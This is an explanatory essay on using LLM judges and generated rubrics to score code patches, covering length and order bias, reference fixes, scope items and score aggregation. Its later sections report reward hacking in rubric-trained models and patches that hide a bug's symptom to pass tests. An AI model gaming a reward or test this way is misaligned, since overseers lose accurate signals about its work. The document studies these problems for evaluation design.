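A direct test would show a judge the same fix with and without unneeded edits, in both orders, and count how often it picks the version with them. Searches of recent preprints found no such test, though one may exist. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from studies where the patches differ in both the fix and the amount of code.

Mittal and colleagues' study included 500 pairs in which a developer had highlighted some code, asked for a change and chosen between edits from two models. The two edits typically differed by about nine lines. Model judges gave explicit, clear code less weight than the developers did. Mittal and colleagues interpret this to mean that judges mainly check whether an edit was made "correctly and minimally", while developers also welcome improvements in structure and readability.

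If that interpretation of the weight on clarity is right, judges may favor narrow edits more than developers do, but the comparison doesn't isolate the size of the diff. One of the study's examples shows the reverse, with a judge choosing the more robust edit and the developer choosing the one with fewer safeguards. In another example, for code completion, five of eight judges preferred the version without a special case for the first element, while the developer chose the version with it. The examples don't show how often each pattern occurs.

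The developers' choices also complicate the standard because they suggest that some people like an edit that tidies the code. The annotators in the study by Zhu and colleagues overwhelmingly preferred the repair closer to the original, but their task was different. Zhu and colleagues asked about repairs to small bugs, whereas a developer who asks for an edit in a code editor may be adding something new. A targeted patch can also include clearer code within the requested change, so a team shouldn't penalize that code merely because a terser version exists.

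Grammar correction is a useful comparison because a corrector can also change only the errors or rewrite the sentence. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports the preferences of three model judges, keeping only the pairs on which all three agreed. When the judges compared a rewrite directly with a minimal edit, they chose the rewrite 601 times and the minimal edit 560 times, which is close to an even split. The overall win rates suggest a stronger preference for rewriting, since a version of GPT-4o prompted to rewrite won 69.6% of its comparisons and a version prompted to make minimal edits won 53.8%.

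The overall win rates differ mainly because each version also faced other opponents. Similarly, a model that writes large patches may get high marks from a judge because its competitors are weak or because its fixes are better. Only direct comparisons with the fix held constant can show whether the extra code helped.

### Why a diff may mislead a judge

There are still good reasons to expect judges to have trouble with diffs. Suppose a judge sees the request about the missing last window and the two patches for `window_means`, but not the rest of the repository. One patch adds a type check whose purpose is obvious from the added lines, and it looks like it handles a case that the other patch missed. It is harder to see that the check breaks any caller that passes a tuple, because those callers aren't in the diff. The narrow patch's main advantage is that it leaves other code alone, but most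 of that code isn't in the diff either.

The judge may also be unable to tell whether either fix works. A developer who has run the tests knows that both patches repair the loop. A judge without the test results may treat the extra check as protection against a mistake. The judge is also unaffected by the time it takes to review the extra lines.

Mittal and colleagues offer some support for the explanation that missing context makes judges favor larger patches. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code did what it was supposed to do, which a judge can verify from the code itself, and less weight to clarity, which may depend on a team's conventions. That result concerns completions, though, and doesn't establish that missing context has this effect on patches.

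A team can at least give the judge the missing context: the original file, the code that calls the changed function and the test results for both patches. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning code with planted bugs, goes further. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives three diffs comparing the clean, buggy and repaired versions with one another, along with a record of which planted changes cause harm and which are decoys with no effect. The judge then answers two yes-or-no questions, whether the patch fixes the harmful changes and whether the repair is valid rather than a bypass of the fault. A patch that changes only decoys fails, even if the program's score recovers.

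With a record of which edits matter, the judge doesn't have to guess. The same idea would work for over-editing if a team recorded the test results after reverting each block of a patch, although tests miss some needed edits. The two questions in *BuggyMLE* wouldn't catch over-editing on their own, because a patch can fix every harmful change, add 60 unneeded lines and still pass both.

### Instructions and reasoning prompts

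The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. None of the studies above measures the effect of this instruction, and none of the nine strategies that Soumik compared is built around it. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but as an untested suggestion.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a one-sentence note about length halved how often a small judge picked the first answer. An instruction about length could therefore overcorrect and make a judge choose short patches that leave work unfinished. The judge needs to look at the extra lines and decide whether the request requires them, so "identify each edit the request doesn't need" is a better instruction than "ignore length," though its effect would also need testing.

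Soumik measured several broader changes to the prompt. The most relevant results come from LLMBar, where each instruction has two answers, one clearly better and the other superficially appealing. A padded patch can have a similar superficial appeal. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer on about 200 of these pairs.

| Judge | Plain prompt | General rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Order swapping |
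|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict helped Claude most, by 13 points, while the other judges gained 4 points or less. Reasoning is therefore worth including, but it may not make every judge much harder to distract.

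The general rubric barely changed agreement for four judges and lowered Llama's by 8 points. It asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. When scoring patches, a judge could easily credit needless checks under "completeness," and none of the five criteria penalizes unrequested changes. A rubric written for targeted patches might do better, but these results don't support adding a generic one.

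None of the strategies reduced verbosity bias consistently across the judges. A prompt can improve a judge's agreement with people without reducing its preference for longer answers, so a team has to measure the two separately.

Moon and colleagues asked the judge to write test cases and use them to assess the program. Gemini 2.0 Flash still became more lenient when one dummy function was added to the program. Its acceptance rate rose by 4.0 points for correct programs and 5.2 for incorrect ones, compared with 1.9 and 6.7 under the original prompt. The new prompt made the judge less sensitive to misleading comments but lowered its accuracy on unmodified programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. A team that has real tests should run them and give the judge the results.

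Scoring each answer separately is another common precaution. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* does this to avoid order effects and limit verbosity bias, since the judge never sees a longer answer next to a shorter one. Separate scoring may reduce the influence of length differences, but added code can still affect the judgment. When Moon and colleagues had judges assess programs one at a time, adding eight dummy functions still made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient.

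### Reference answers

A reference answer shows the judge what a good solution looks like. Lin measured its effect by having the same judges regrade the answers to 12 questions with less guidance. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. It is 1 when the judges are interchangeable.

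Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, so the criteria made almost no difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. Reliability fell most on questions that judges could check only against the official answer. On a mathematics question that they could solve themselves, the judges still separated good answers from weak ones.

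This suggests giving the judge a known minimal fix when it grades patches. As with the exam questions that needed an official answer, the judge often can't determine on its own whether an edit is needed, because that depends on facts about the repository. But exam grading mostly checks whether an answer contains the right content, and a padded patch would pass that check as easily as a clean one. The prompt must therefore also specify how to treat edits that go beyond the reference fix.

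*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual prompt for a patch judge as containing the task, the correct patch as a reference, and the patch under review. In that paper, a judge with a rubric rejected 219 of 504 patches (43.5%) that had passed the tests for the bug. Some of the rejected patches fixed the bug in a way the rubric explicitly ruled out. A judge with specific guidance can therefore reject working code, as labeling for scope requires.

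Some of those rejections were wrong, including five in which the judge cited compilation errors in patches that had passed their tests. The study also doesn't compare verdicts with and without the reference, so it can't show how much the reference contributed. Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference would reduce the biases they found.

A judge that treats the developer's reference patch as the only acceptable solution may mark a valid alternative as an unrequested change, or accept unneeded edits because the developer made similar ones. The prompt should describe the reference as one working fix and ask the judge to check each difference against the request.

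### Order swapping

In order swapping, a team has the model judge compare two patches twice, reversing their order the second time. The team records a win only if the same patch wins both times, and a tie otherwise.

The measured effect of answer order depends on the test. When Soumik showed judges two identical answers, none favored a position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But on ordinary pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties 32.8% of the time after order swapping. A judge may have no overall preference for the first position and still reverse its verdict on many close pairs.

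Close pairs seem to be common among code edits. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the developer on 40.8% of all edit pairs. On pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the two edits were swapped, it agreed 53.4% of the time, barely better than chance. If the 40.8% counts unstable verdicts as errors, as the scores suggest, about a quarter of GPT-5's verdicts changed with the order or were invalid.

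Soumik found that order swapping raised agreement with people on ordinary chat questions by 0.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the judge. On LLMBar it lowered agreement for all five judges, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties, which the benchmark counts as errors. This matters less for preference data, because a team can drop the tied pairs, which loses some data but adds no wrong labels.

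Order swapping can't remove a preference for larger patches, because the larger patch is still larger in either position. Dropping the ties can even make the problem worse. Suppose a judge picks the padded patch 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 70%. If the two verdicts are independent, the results are:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Padded patch wins both times | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
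| Narrow patch wins both times | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| The verdicts disagree, so the team drops the pair | 0.44 |

Among the pairs that remain, the padded patch wins 0.48/0.56, or 86%. A larger share of the labels are now wrong, even though they look more reliable because each one passed a check. Real verdicts on the same pair are unlikely to be fully independent, so the share of wrong labels would usually rise by less.

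Order swapping is still useful for finding pairs where the judge's choice depends on the order of the patches. Before relying on swapping for labels, a team should test the judge on pairs where one patch is padded and the better patch is already known. If the padded patch usually wins in both positions, the team needs to change the prompt or the judge, because more swapping won't correct the judge's preference for padding.

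## Writing rubric items on unrequested changes

If a judge keeps choosing padded patches, a team can replace the general question of which patch is better with specific rubric items about what a patch should leave alone. A loose item such as "the patch is minimal" can let the judge pass almost any extra edit, but a strict one may cause it to fail a correct patch that fixes the bug somewhere the item's writer didn't expect.

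### Items from an agent that has read the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an AI agent write a separate rubric for each issue. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their method has three steps:

1. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It can search and read the code for up to 30 turns, but it can't see the human fix or the benchmark's hidden tests.
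2. It writes items on four axes and gives each one a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have).
3. A judge, GPT-5, reads the issue, one patch and the items, and marks each item as met or not met. It can't open the repository.

| Axis | Number of items | What the agent's instructions ask for |
|---|---|---|
| File Change | 4–8 | "Penalize unrelated file churn; reward minimal, reversible diffs tied to the stated bug" |
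| Spec Alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue describes |
| Integrity | 3–6 | No weakened tests, "mass renames, or dependency churn," and no change to public interfaces unless the issue requires it |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The diff implies the right behavior when the program runs |

Raghavendra and colleagues also describe the Integrity axis as forbidding broad refactors, but the agent's instructions never mention refactors. A team that reuses the prompt should add that prohibition. Otherwise a rubric will cover refactoring only if the agent happens to write a File Change item about it.

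The instructions also require each item to test one thing, name the relevant files or symbols, and make sense on its own. To check consistency, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 of Claude's items five times each. GPT-5's verdict changed on 2% of them, compared with 9% of the items that the smaller Qwen3-32B wrote. A team can't label pairs with an item if the judge's answer keeps changing, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

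Reading the repository makes rubric items more specific, but not always better for judging scope. For one parser bug, Claude wrote an item from the issue alone that required the patch to handle relational operators "without touching unrelated operators." After reading the code, Claude wrote a second item that required a `visit_Compare` method in a class named `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. The second item is easier for the judge to check, but it doesn't limit other changes, and a correct fix without that method would fail it.

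### How well the rubrics choose patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They sampled 16 patches for each issue, selected the one with the highest rubric score and ran the hidden tests on it. The table shows the share of issues resolved for the two models that wrote the patches.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
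| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics did best for both models, beating the judge's direct estimate by 3.5 and 4.0 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, though, so either lead alone could be partly luck. Access to the repository helped. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, the share of resolved issues fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

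These results measure correctness, so a selected patch with 60 unneeded lines counts as a success if it passes, and the table can't show whether the File Change items led to narrower choices. The scores on each axis are more informative. Patches that passed the tests had nearly full marks on Spec Alignment and Integrity but lost points on File Change, which Raghavendra and colleagues attribute to edits that went too far. If those edits were unneeded, the items caught a problem the tests missed, but the items may instead have been too strict and penalized good patches.

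In an audit of 100 issues, Raghavendra and colleagues took patches that passed the tests but had a rubric score below 0.7, and asked GPT-5 to classify each failed item. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failures as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as low-utility, typically because the item required one particular fix, repeated another item or didn't match the actual tests.

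These percentages cover all four axes, so they don't show how often the File Change items were wrong. GPT-5 also both failed the patches and classified the failures, and it treated the human fix as part of the specification when classifying them. It could therefore have labeled an item useful just because the item described what the human had done, so the audit may undercount items that are too strict.

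### Items that correct patches fail

The example rubrics from Raghavendra and colleagues show that File Change items can be too strict. For a bug in Django, a Python web framework, one item limits the patch to a single method "between lines 1218–1230" of one file. A correct fix that adds a small helper below that method would fail that item. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, one item requires a change to `figure.py`, so a patch that changes only `cbook.py` would fail it, even though another item in the same rubric also accepts a fix in `cbook.py`.

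The Matplotlib rubric also requires a new test in a named file. A patch without one can still do everything the developer asked.

Human fixes run into the same problem. They averaged 0.82 out of 1 when Raghavendra and colleagues scored them with Claude's rubrics. The researchers found that scores were high, except for recurring lower scores on File Change, because its items could be more exact about the location and extent of the edit than the human fix was.

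Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, revised the agent's instructions to address this. They kept the four axes but added rules, including these:

- Any correct implementation must be able to meet every item. An item should not require a particular function name or formula if others would work.
- An item should not specify where the new code goes unless the issue does. It can ask for a change "somewhere in the diff" instead.
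- The judge must be able to check the item from the issue and the diff alone.
- Items about added tests, documentation or changelog entries get the lowest weight, 1.
- An item can have the highest weight, 3, only if a patch that fails it would be incorrect.

One rubric from Gerek and colleagues has a scope item that works reasonably well. The rubric scores patches for a Django form that crashed when a user entered a year too large for the computer to handle. The item requires a patch to change only `widgets.py` "among production files," so a patch can add tests without penalty. Of the 15 patches the researchers scored, 13 made the same basic repair. Nine of these changed only `widgets.py` and scored 1.0. The other four also changed other files and scored 0.909, losing 2 of the rubric's 22 points, which matches the weight of the scope item.

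The same rubric also shows that the first rule is hard to follow. Two items required the form's existing fallback text after the error, but the human fix returned a fixed string, so it scored only 0.773. The issue had not specified either result.

### The remaining bias toward the human fix

Gerek and colleagues scored the human fixes for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The average was 0.814, about the same as the 0.82 that Raghavendra and colleagues found with the earlier instructions. The two studies used different models to write and judge the rubrics, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives no sign that the revision made the rubrics fairer to human fixes.

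File Change was again the weakest axis, averaging 0.750, compared with 0.819 for Spec Alignment, 0.834 for Runtime and 0.883 for Integrity. Gerek and colleagues point out that a human fix can fail an item because the item is too strict, the fix has a real shortcoming or the judge made a mistake. Over-editing by the developers probably explains little of the loss, since the median human fix changed seven lines in one file.

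Among patches that passed the tests, they then compared those that resembled the human fix with those that didn't. To measure resemblance, they replaced variable names, numbers and text strings with placeholders, then counted how many of the human fix's three-token sequences also appeared in the patch. A patch counted as resembling the human fix if it contained at least half of those sequences.

| Items | Patches that resemble the human fix | Patches written differently |
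|---|---|---|
| All axes | 0.872 | 0.777 |
| File Change only | 0.793 | 0.680 |

Unneeded code doesn't lower this measure of resemblance, so padding alone would not move a patch into the second group. Patches written differently might contain more unneeded edits on average, but Gerek and colleagues attribute the gap to rubric items that describe where and how the human made the change. The agent wasn't shown the human fix, but it may have seen these public repositories during training or guessed the most obvious place for a repair.

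Another result suggests that File Change items measure more than scope. Gerek and colleagues calculated how often a passing patch outscored a failing one for the same issue, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. File Change items alone achieved 0.773, slightly above the 0.766 for Spec Alignment. This would be surprising if the items tested only for unneeded edits, because a wrong patch can easily be narrow. Failing patches may also contain more stray edits, but many File Change items require a particular repair, so they partly test correctness. A team that wants a separate measure of scope should move those requirements to another axis.

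The agent's instructions may contribute to the bias. Gerek and colleagues added their rules to a template that still included the instruction to "bind each item to exact paths/symbols/tokens." An agent that follows this instruction closely will tend to name one location even when it should allow several under the new rules.

The agent also ignored the weight limit at times. In one Django issue, a developer asked for a new default value for a setting, and the human fix changed one line. The rubric gave 2 points each to items about updating the documentation and a test, although the limit was 1. The human fix did neither and earned 16 of 21 points, or 0.76. With weights of 1, it would have earned 16 of 19, or 0.84. A simple program could check the weights before a team uses the rubric, if the agent labels the items about tests and documentation.

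How Gerek and colleagues tuned the instructions creates another problem for anyone interested in scope. Their automated search tried different versions of the instructions and scored the resulting rubrics on patches with known test results. A patch that passed the tests contributed its rubric score, so the search favored rubrics that gave passing patches perfect scores. A failing patch contributed 1 if its rubric score was below 1, and 0 otherwise.

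Suppose a patch passes the tests but includes a needless type check. If a rubric has nine equally weighted items and one correctly penalizes the check, the patch scores 8/9, or 0.89. Without that item, it scores 1. The search therefore favors rules that leave the item out. A team that tunes instructions for scope should instead use padded pairs and reward rubrics that score the narrow patch above the padded one.

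### A small patch that hides the symptom

Scope items alone aren't enough to determine which patch is better, because a small patch may only hide the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues give an example from Matplotlib, issue 26291. Saving a figure with its margins trimmed caused a crash if the figure contained an inset, a small plot placed inside a larger one. Matplotlib calculated the inset's position without a renderer, the object that draws the figure, and later code needed one.

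Qwen3-32B wrote a patch that returns an empty box whenever the renderer is missing. In simplified form, it adds:

```python
if renderer is None:
    return empty_box
```

The patch also returns an empty box if certain errors occur later. It passes the hidden tests because the crash is gone. But Matplotlib now ignores the inset when it trims the margins, so the inset is no longer placed correctly in the saved figure.

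The patch looks good on scope. It adds about a dozen lines to one method and leaves the parent class and the other locator classes alone, as several File Change items require. Two other File Change items require the method to set `self.figure` before it calculates the inset's size. The patch doesn't do this, so those items count against it, but they would also count against a better fix such as this one:

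```python
if renderer is None:
    renderer = ax.figure._get_renderer()
```

This version supplies the missing renderer and lets the normal calculation continue. It is even smaller than the patch with the empty box, but it fails the same two items because it never sets `self.figure`.

A Runtime item in the same rubric correctly distinguishes the two patches by requiring the fix to preserve the "correct positioning and sizing of inset axes." The patch that produces the empty box fails, while any fix that places the inset correctly can pass. Every rubric for a bug needs at least one item like this that describes the result the user should get, and a scoring rule that prevents a patch's small size from making up for a failure on that item.

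An item can also name nearby behavior that the patch must preserve. The fix for another Django issue was supposed to stop a model's default ordering from affecting how a query groups its results. One patch removed the effect of all ordering, including ordering the developer had explicitly requested. It passed the tests, but the judge found that it didn't meet a rubric item requiring explicit ordering to keep working. An item like this can catch a harmful unrequested change in any file or function, so it doesn't need to restrict where the fix goes.

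The overall score for that patch was much less reliable. The patch received only 0.083, partly because other items required the human's method and partly because the judge marked some behavior as missing when the patch had preserved it. A team that reads only the total would not know which failures were justified.

### Scope-creep items for whole agent runs

A team can also judge everything an agent did during a task, including steps that leave no trace in the final patch. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, which studies a method where one model proposes several actions at each step and another chooses among them. Their judge looked for 28 kinds of bad behavior in 360 agent runs on 36 difficult command-line tasks.

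One of the behaviors was "scope creep," from a list by Wang and colleagues, with the short definition "Added unrequested functionality." Without the selection method, the judge flagged scope creep in 1% of runs for each of the two models that proposed actions. Each model had 36 such runs, and the judge evaluated each run twice, so 1% is about one flag in 72 evaluations. Selecting among actions changed the rate by at most one percentage point.

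Agents may over-edit more often than this suggests. Many of the tasks asked the agent to build something new, so there was less existing code to change needlessly. The item also covers only added functionality, which may exclude a renamed variable or a rewritten function. The judge had to look for 12 other behaviors in the same reading and flagged one only when it found specific evidence. If it overlooked an unrequested edit, the run counted as clean.

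Another item on the list shows why each item should test only one thing. The judge flags "broke existing behavior" if the agent doesn't check that the rest of the system still works, misses references that need updating, or changes behavior that nobody asked it to change. An agent could therefore receive the same flag for editing too much or too little. The judge flagged 3% of one model's runs and 8% of the other's, but those figures don't show how many involved an unrequested change.

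SWE-TRACE (Han et al., 2026) also uses rubrics to evaluate an agent's steps. According to Bhandari and colleagues, it applies them in training and to discard weak attempts while the agent is working. Judging steps could help a team catch an unneeded edit before later code depends on it. But for labeling finished patches, rubric items about the diff are simpler because the judge has far less to read.

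### Rewriting a vague item

The `window_means` example shows how to turn a vague item into a useful one. The developer's request is still "The last window is missing from the output. Please fix." Suppose the agent writing the rubric finds a workaround in another file, `report.py`, which calculates the missing mean and adds it to the list. Once the function is fixed, the workaround will add the last mean a second time, so a complete patch has to remove it.

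The first draft of the item is:

> The patch is minimal.

This doesn't tell the judge what to compare the patch with. It might fail a patch for removing the workaround, or accept a type check because the patch is still short. The first improvement is to name the region where the patch may change code:

> The patch changes only `window_means`.

The judge can now check the item by looking at the diff, but a correct patch fails because it also has to change `report.py`. The next version exempts the required change and leaves room for tests:

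> Outside `window_means`, the patch changes no non-test code except the workaround in `report.py`.

The judge couldn't have inferred this exemption from the diff alone, so the agent has to find such cases while it can still read the repository, then write them into the item. For a request that adds a required argument to a function with twelve callers, the item would similarly exempt edits to the calls that need the new argument.

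This version says nothing about needless code inside `window_means`. It would be tempting to add "and makes no unnecessary changes inside it," but then the judge would have to give one verdict on two questions. A separate item can cover input checks:

> Inside `window_means`, the patch adds no input check unless the request asks for it or the fix needs it.

Further items can cover renamed variables and reformatted code. The agent should write such items only for changes that are plausible in the task, because adding many items that every patch meets makes each failure count for less.

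The last step is to ask for evidence. The final versions are:

> **Code outside the function.** Outside `window_means`, the patch changes no non-test code except the workaround in `report.py`. If not, quote each changed line that breaks this rule.
>
> **Input checks.** Inside `window_means`, the patch adds no input check unless the request asks for it or the fix needs it. If not, quote each check that breaks this rule.

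Before using the items, a team should try them on patches for which it already knows the right verdicts:

| Patch | Code outside the function | Input checks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the loop and removes the workaround | met | met |
| Does the same and adds a regression test | met | met |
| Corrects the loop, removes the workaround and adds a type check | met | not met: `if not isinstance(values, list):` |
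| Corrects the loop, removes the workaround and renames an unrelated function in `report.py` | not met: the renamed line | met |
| Changes nothing | met | met |

The empty patch in the last row meets both items, so the rubric also needs presence criteria for the final window and the removal of the workaround. If the developer had asked for an error when `values` is not a list, the type check would meet the second item as written. The team should also include a valid fix that looks different from the human one, such as a loop that uses `len(values) + 1 - size`. If a patch that seems correct fails an item, a person should read both the patch and the item before deciding which is wrong.

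Asking the judge to quote each unneeded line makes its mistakes easier to catch. A program can confirm that each quoted line appears among the patch's changes and send the verdict back if one doesn't. A person can then check whether the line was unneeded without reading the whole patch. This won't catch an edit that the judge overlooks, so the prompt should also require the judge to list every changed function before marking the rubric items.

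Two cases from Gerek and colleagues suggest that judges need this kind of guidance. In one, a developer asked for two methods in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, to accept a new type of input. A patch changed those methods but also edited similar ones in two other files, and one of the extra edits contained a misplaced line that prevented the library from loading. The patch still scored 0.943, and the judge marked every Integrity and Runtime item as met. A list of changes outside the requested methods would have included the misplaced line, although running the tests finds such errors more reliably.

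The second case is the Django issue about a new default setting. Twelve patches made the same effective change to the setting, and four rubric items depended only on that change. The judge marked all four items as met for three of the four patches that changed nothing else, but for only two of the eight that also changed documentation, tests or another file. The extra files may have influenced the judge's answers to unrelated items, though one issue isn't enough to establish a pattern. Requiring the judge to quote the line behind each failure would make such errors easier to spot.

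None of these studies measured how much asking the judge for quotations improves its verdicts, so a team should compare the judge's accuracy with and without that request. Gerek and colleagues also hid the weights and axis names from the judge so that they couldn't influence its answers, and other teams can easily do the same.

Rubrics are cheap enough to generate one for every issue. In September 2026, Gerek and colleagues paid a median of $0.25 to generate a rubric and about half a cent to judge a patch. At those prices, rubrics for 4,000 issues would cost roughly $1,000, and judging two patches for each issue would add about $40.

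The judge should score both patches in a pair with the same rubric. When Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 issues, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. That difference is as large as the File Change advantage for patches that resemble the human fix, so using different rubrics for the two patches could easily reverse a label.

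## Combining rubric items into a score

A larger patch can get a higher rubric score than a targeted one even when every item is fair and the judge marks each one correctly. The usual score is a weighted sum, so points for extra work can make up for points lost on scope.

### How correct verdicts can favor the rewrite

In the `window_means` example, a complete patch corrects the loop and removes the workaround in `report.py`. Suppose an agent writes seven positive items, weighted from 1 to 3:

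| Item | Weight | Targeted patch | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output includes the last window | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The other windows keep their values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The workaround in `report.py` is gone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A list shorter than `size` still gives an empty result | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A new test covers the last window | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A `size` below 1 raises a clear error | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The docstring includes an example | 1 | 0 | 1 |
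| Total | 16 | 11 | 16 |

The rewrite also renames an unrelated function in `report.py`, which no item covers. It scores 16/16, and the targeted patch scores 11/16.

Now the agent adds the absence criterion from the previous section, that the patch changes no other non-test code, with a weight of 2. The targeted patch meets it and scores 13/18, or 0.72. The rewrite fails it and still scores 16/18, or 0.89. For the targeted patch to win, the weight w of the new item would have to satisfy

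11 + w > 16

so it would have to be above 5, on a scale that ends at 3. Two absence criteria of weight 3 would be enough if the rewrite failed both, but a long rubric also offers more positive points to collect. The rubrics that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Raghavendra and colleagues averaged more than 20 items. If those items have an average weight of 2, one more item of weight 3 makes up only about 7% of the total.

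A different scoring rule can reverse the order without a larger weight. If the team leaves the absence criterion out of the sum and instead halves the score of any patch that fails it, the targeted patch scores 11/16 = 0.6875 and the rewrite scores 0.5.

The team should also question the last three positive items, which the developer didn't ask for. Without them, both patches earn 11 of 11 points, and an absence criterion of weight 1 is enough to separate them (12/12 against 11/12). Deleting such items is the simplest correction, but it's hard to do completely because some extras, such as a regression test, are useful, and a generated rubric may contain others that nobody notices.

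### What models learn from mostly positive items

The same imbalance appears in rubrics used for training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a weighted sum of rubric items as the reward. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 prompts, and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%.

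After training on the medical questions with a strong judge, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%. By the same measure, it met 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

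Mahmoud and colleagues then had three strong models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The prompt for this second comparison wasn't neutral, because it asked for a separate rating of conciseness and told judges to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors.

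Replacing a weak training judge with a strong one reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the medical runs, the fall in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. The remaining loss is consistent with a rubric that has too few penalties, but this evidence is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a second model on a rubric with more absence criteria. They also didn't study code, where tests can catch some of the errors that additions introduce.

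Their study also shows how incomplete answers can earn full credit. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed an item that all three reference judges rejected. In 36.0% of these cases, the item required several things and the answer supplied only some. Most of these items joined two requirements with "and" (32.9% of all cases). The judges made this mistake despite instructions to pass an item only if every part of it held. The weak judge wrongly passed about seven times as many items as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

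Another reason to keep each rubric item to one question is that a judge given "corrects the loop and changes nothing else" may find the corrected loop and award the points without checking the rest of the diff. If both conditions must hold, the judge can assess each one separately and a program can combine the verdicts.

### Scoring items in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes more of the problem to the summing itself. It first measures, before any training, how much the reward rises when correct and relevant material that no criterion required is added to a model's answers. The test used 300 prompts in each of four fields. On a 100-point scale, the reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The added text may have met some criteria by accident or made the judge more lenient. In medicine, deleting the key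 advice from an answer lowered the reward by only 0.9 points.

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns its points only if all its items hold:

group score = 1 if every item in the group holds, otherwise 0

reward = Σ (group weight × group score) / Σ group weights

A group's weight is the sum of its items' weights. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For a medical answer, the condition could be giving advice that delays urgent care.

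In the `window_means` rubric, the first four items could form a "repair" group worth 11 points and the last three an "extras" group worth 5. A patch that leaves the workaround in place but includes all three extras scores 13/16 under the ordinary sum, more than the 11/16 of the complete targeted patch. With groups, it loses all 11 repair points and scores 5/16.

Grouping alone doesn't lower the rewrite's score, which stays at 16/16 because the rewrite meets every item. The repair group also needs a failure clause, such as "fails if the patch changes non-test code that the request doesn't require." With that clause, the rewrite falls to 5/16 and the targeted patch stays at 11/16. When both patches work, the failure clause mostly determines which one scores higher.

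To see how grouping affects training, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The rows for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
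|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original items in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score from the full checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum cut the appropriateness score by 28 points, more than half, and ProRubric recovered about 11 of them. Shorter answers barely helped, so length wasn't the main cause of the loss. This fits Lin's finding that length in exam answers was mostly a proxy for coverage.

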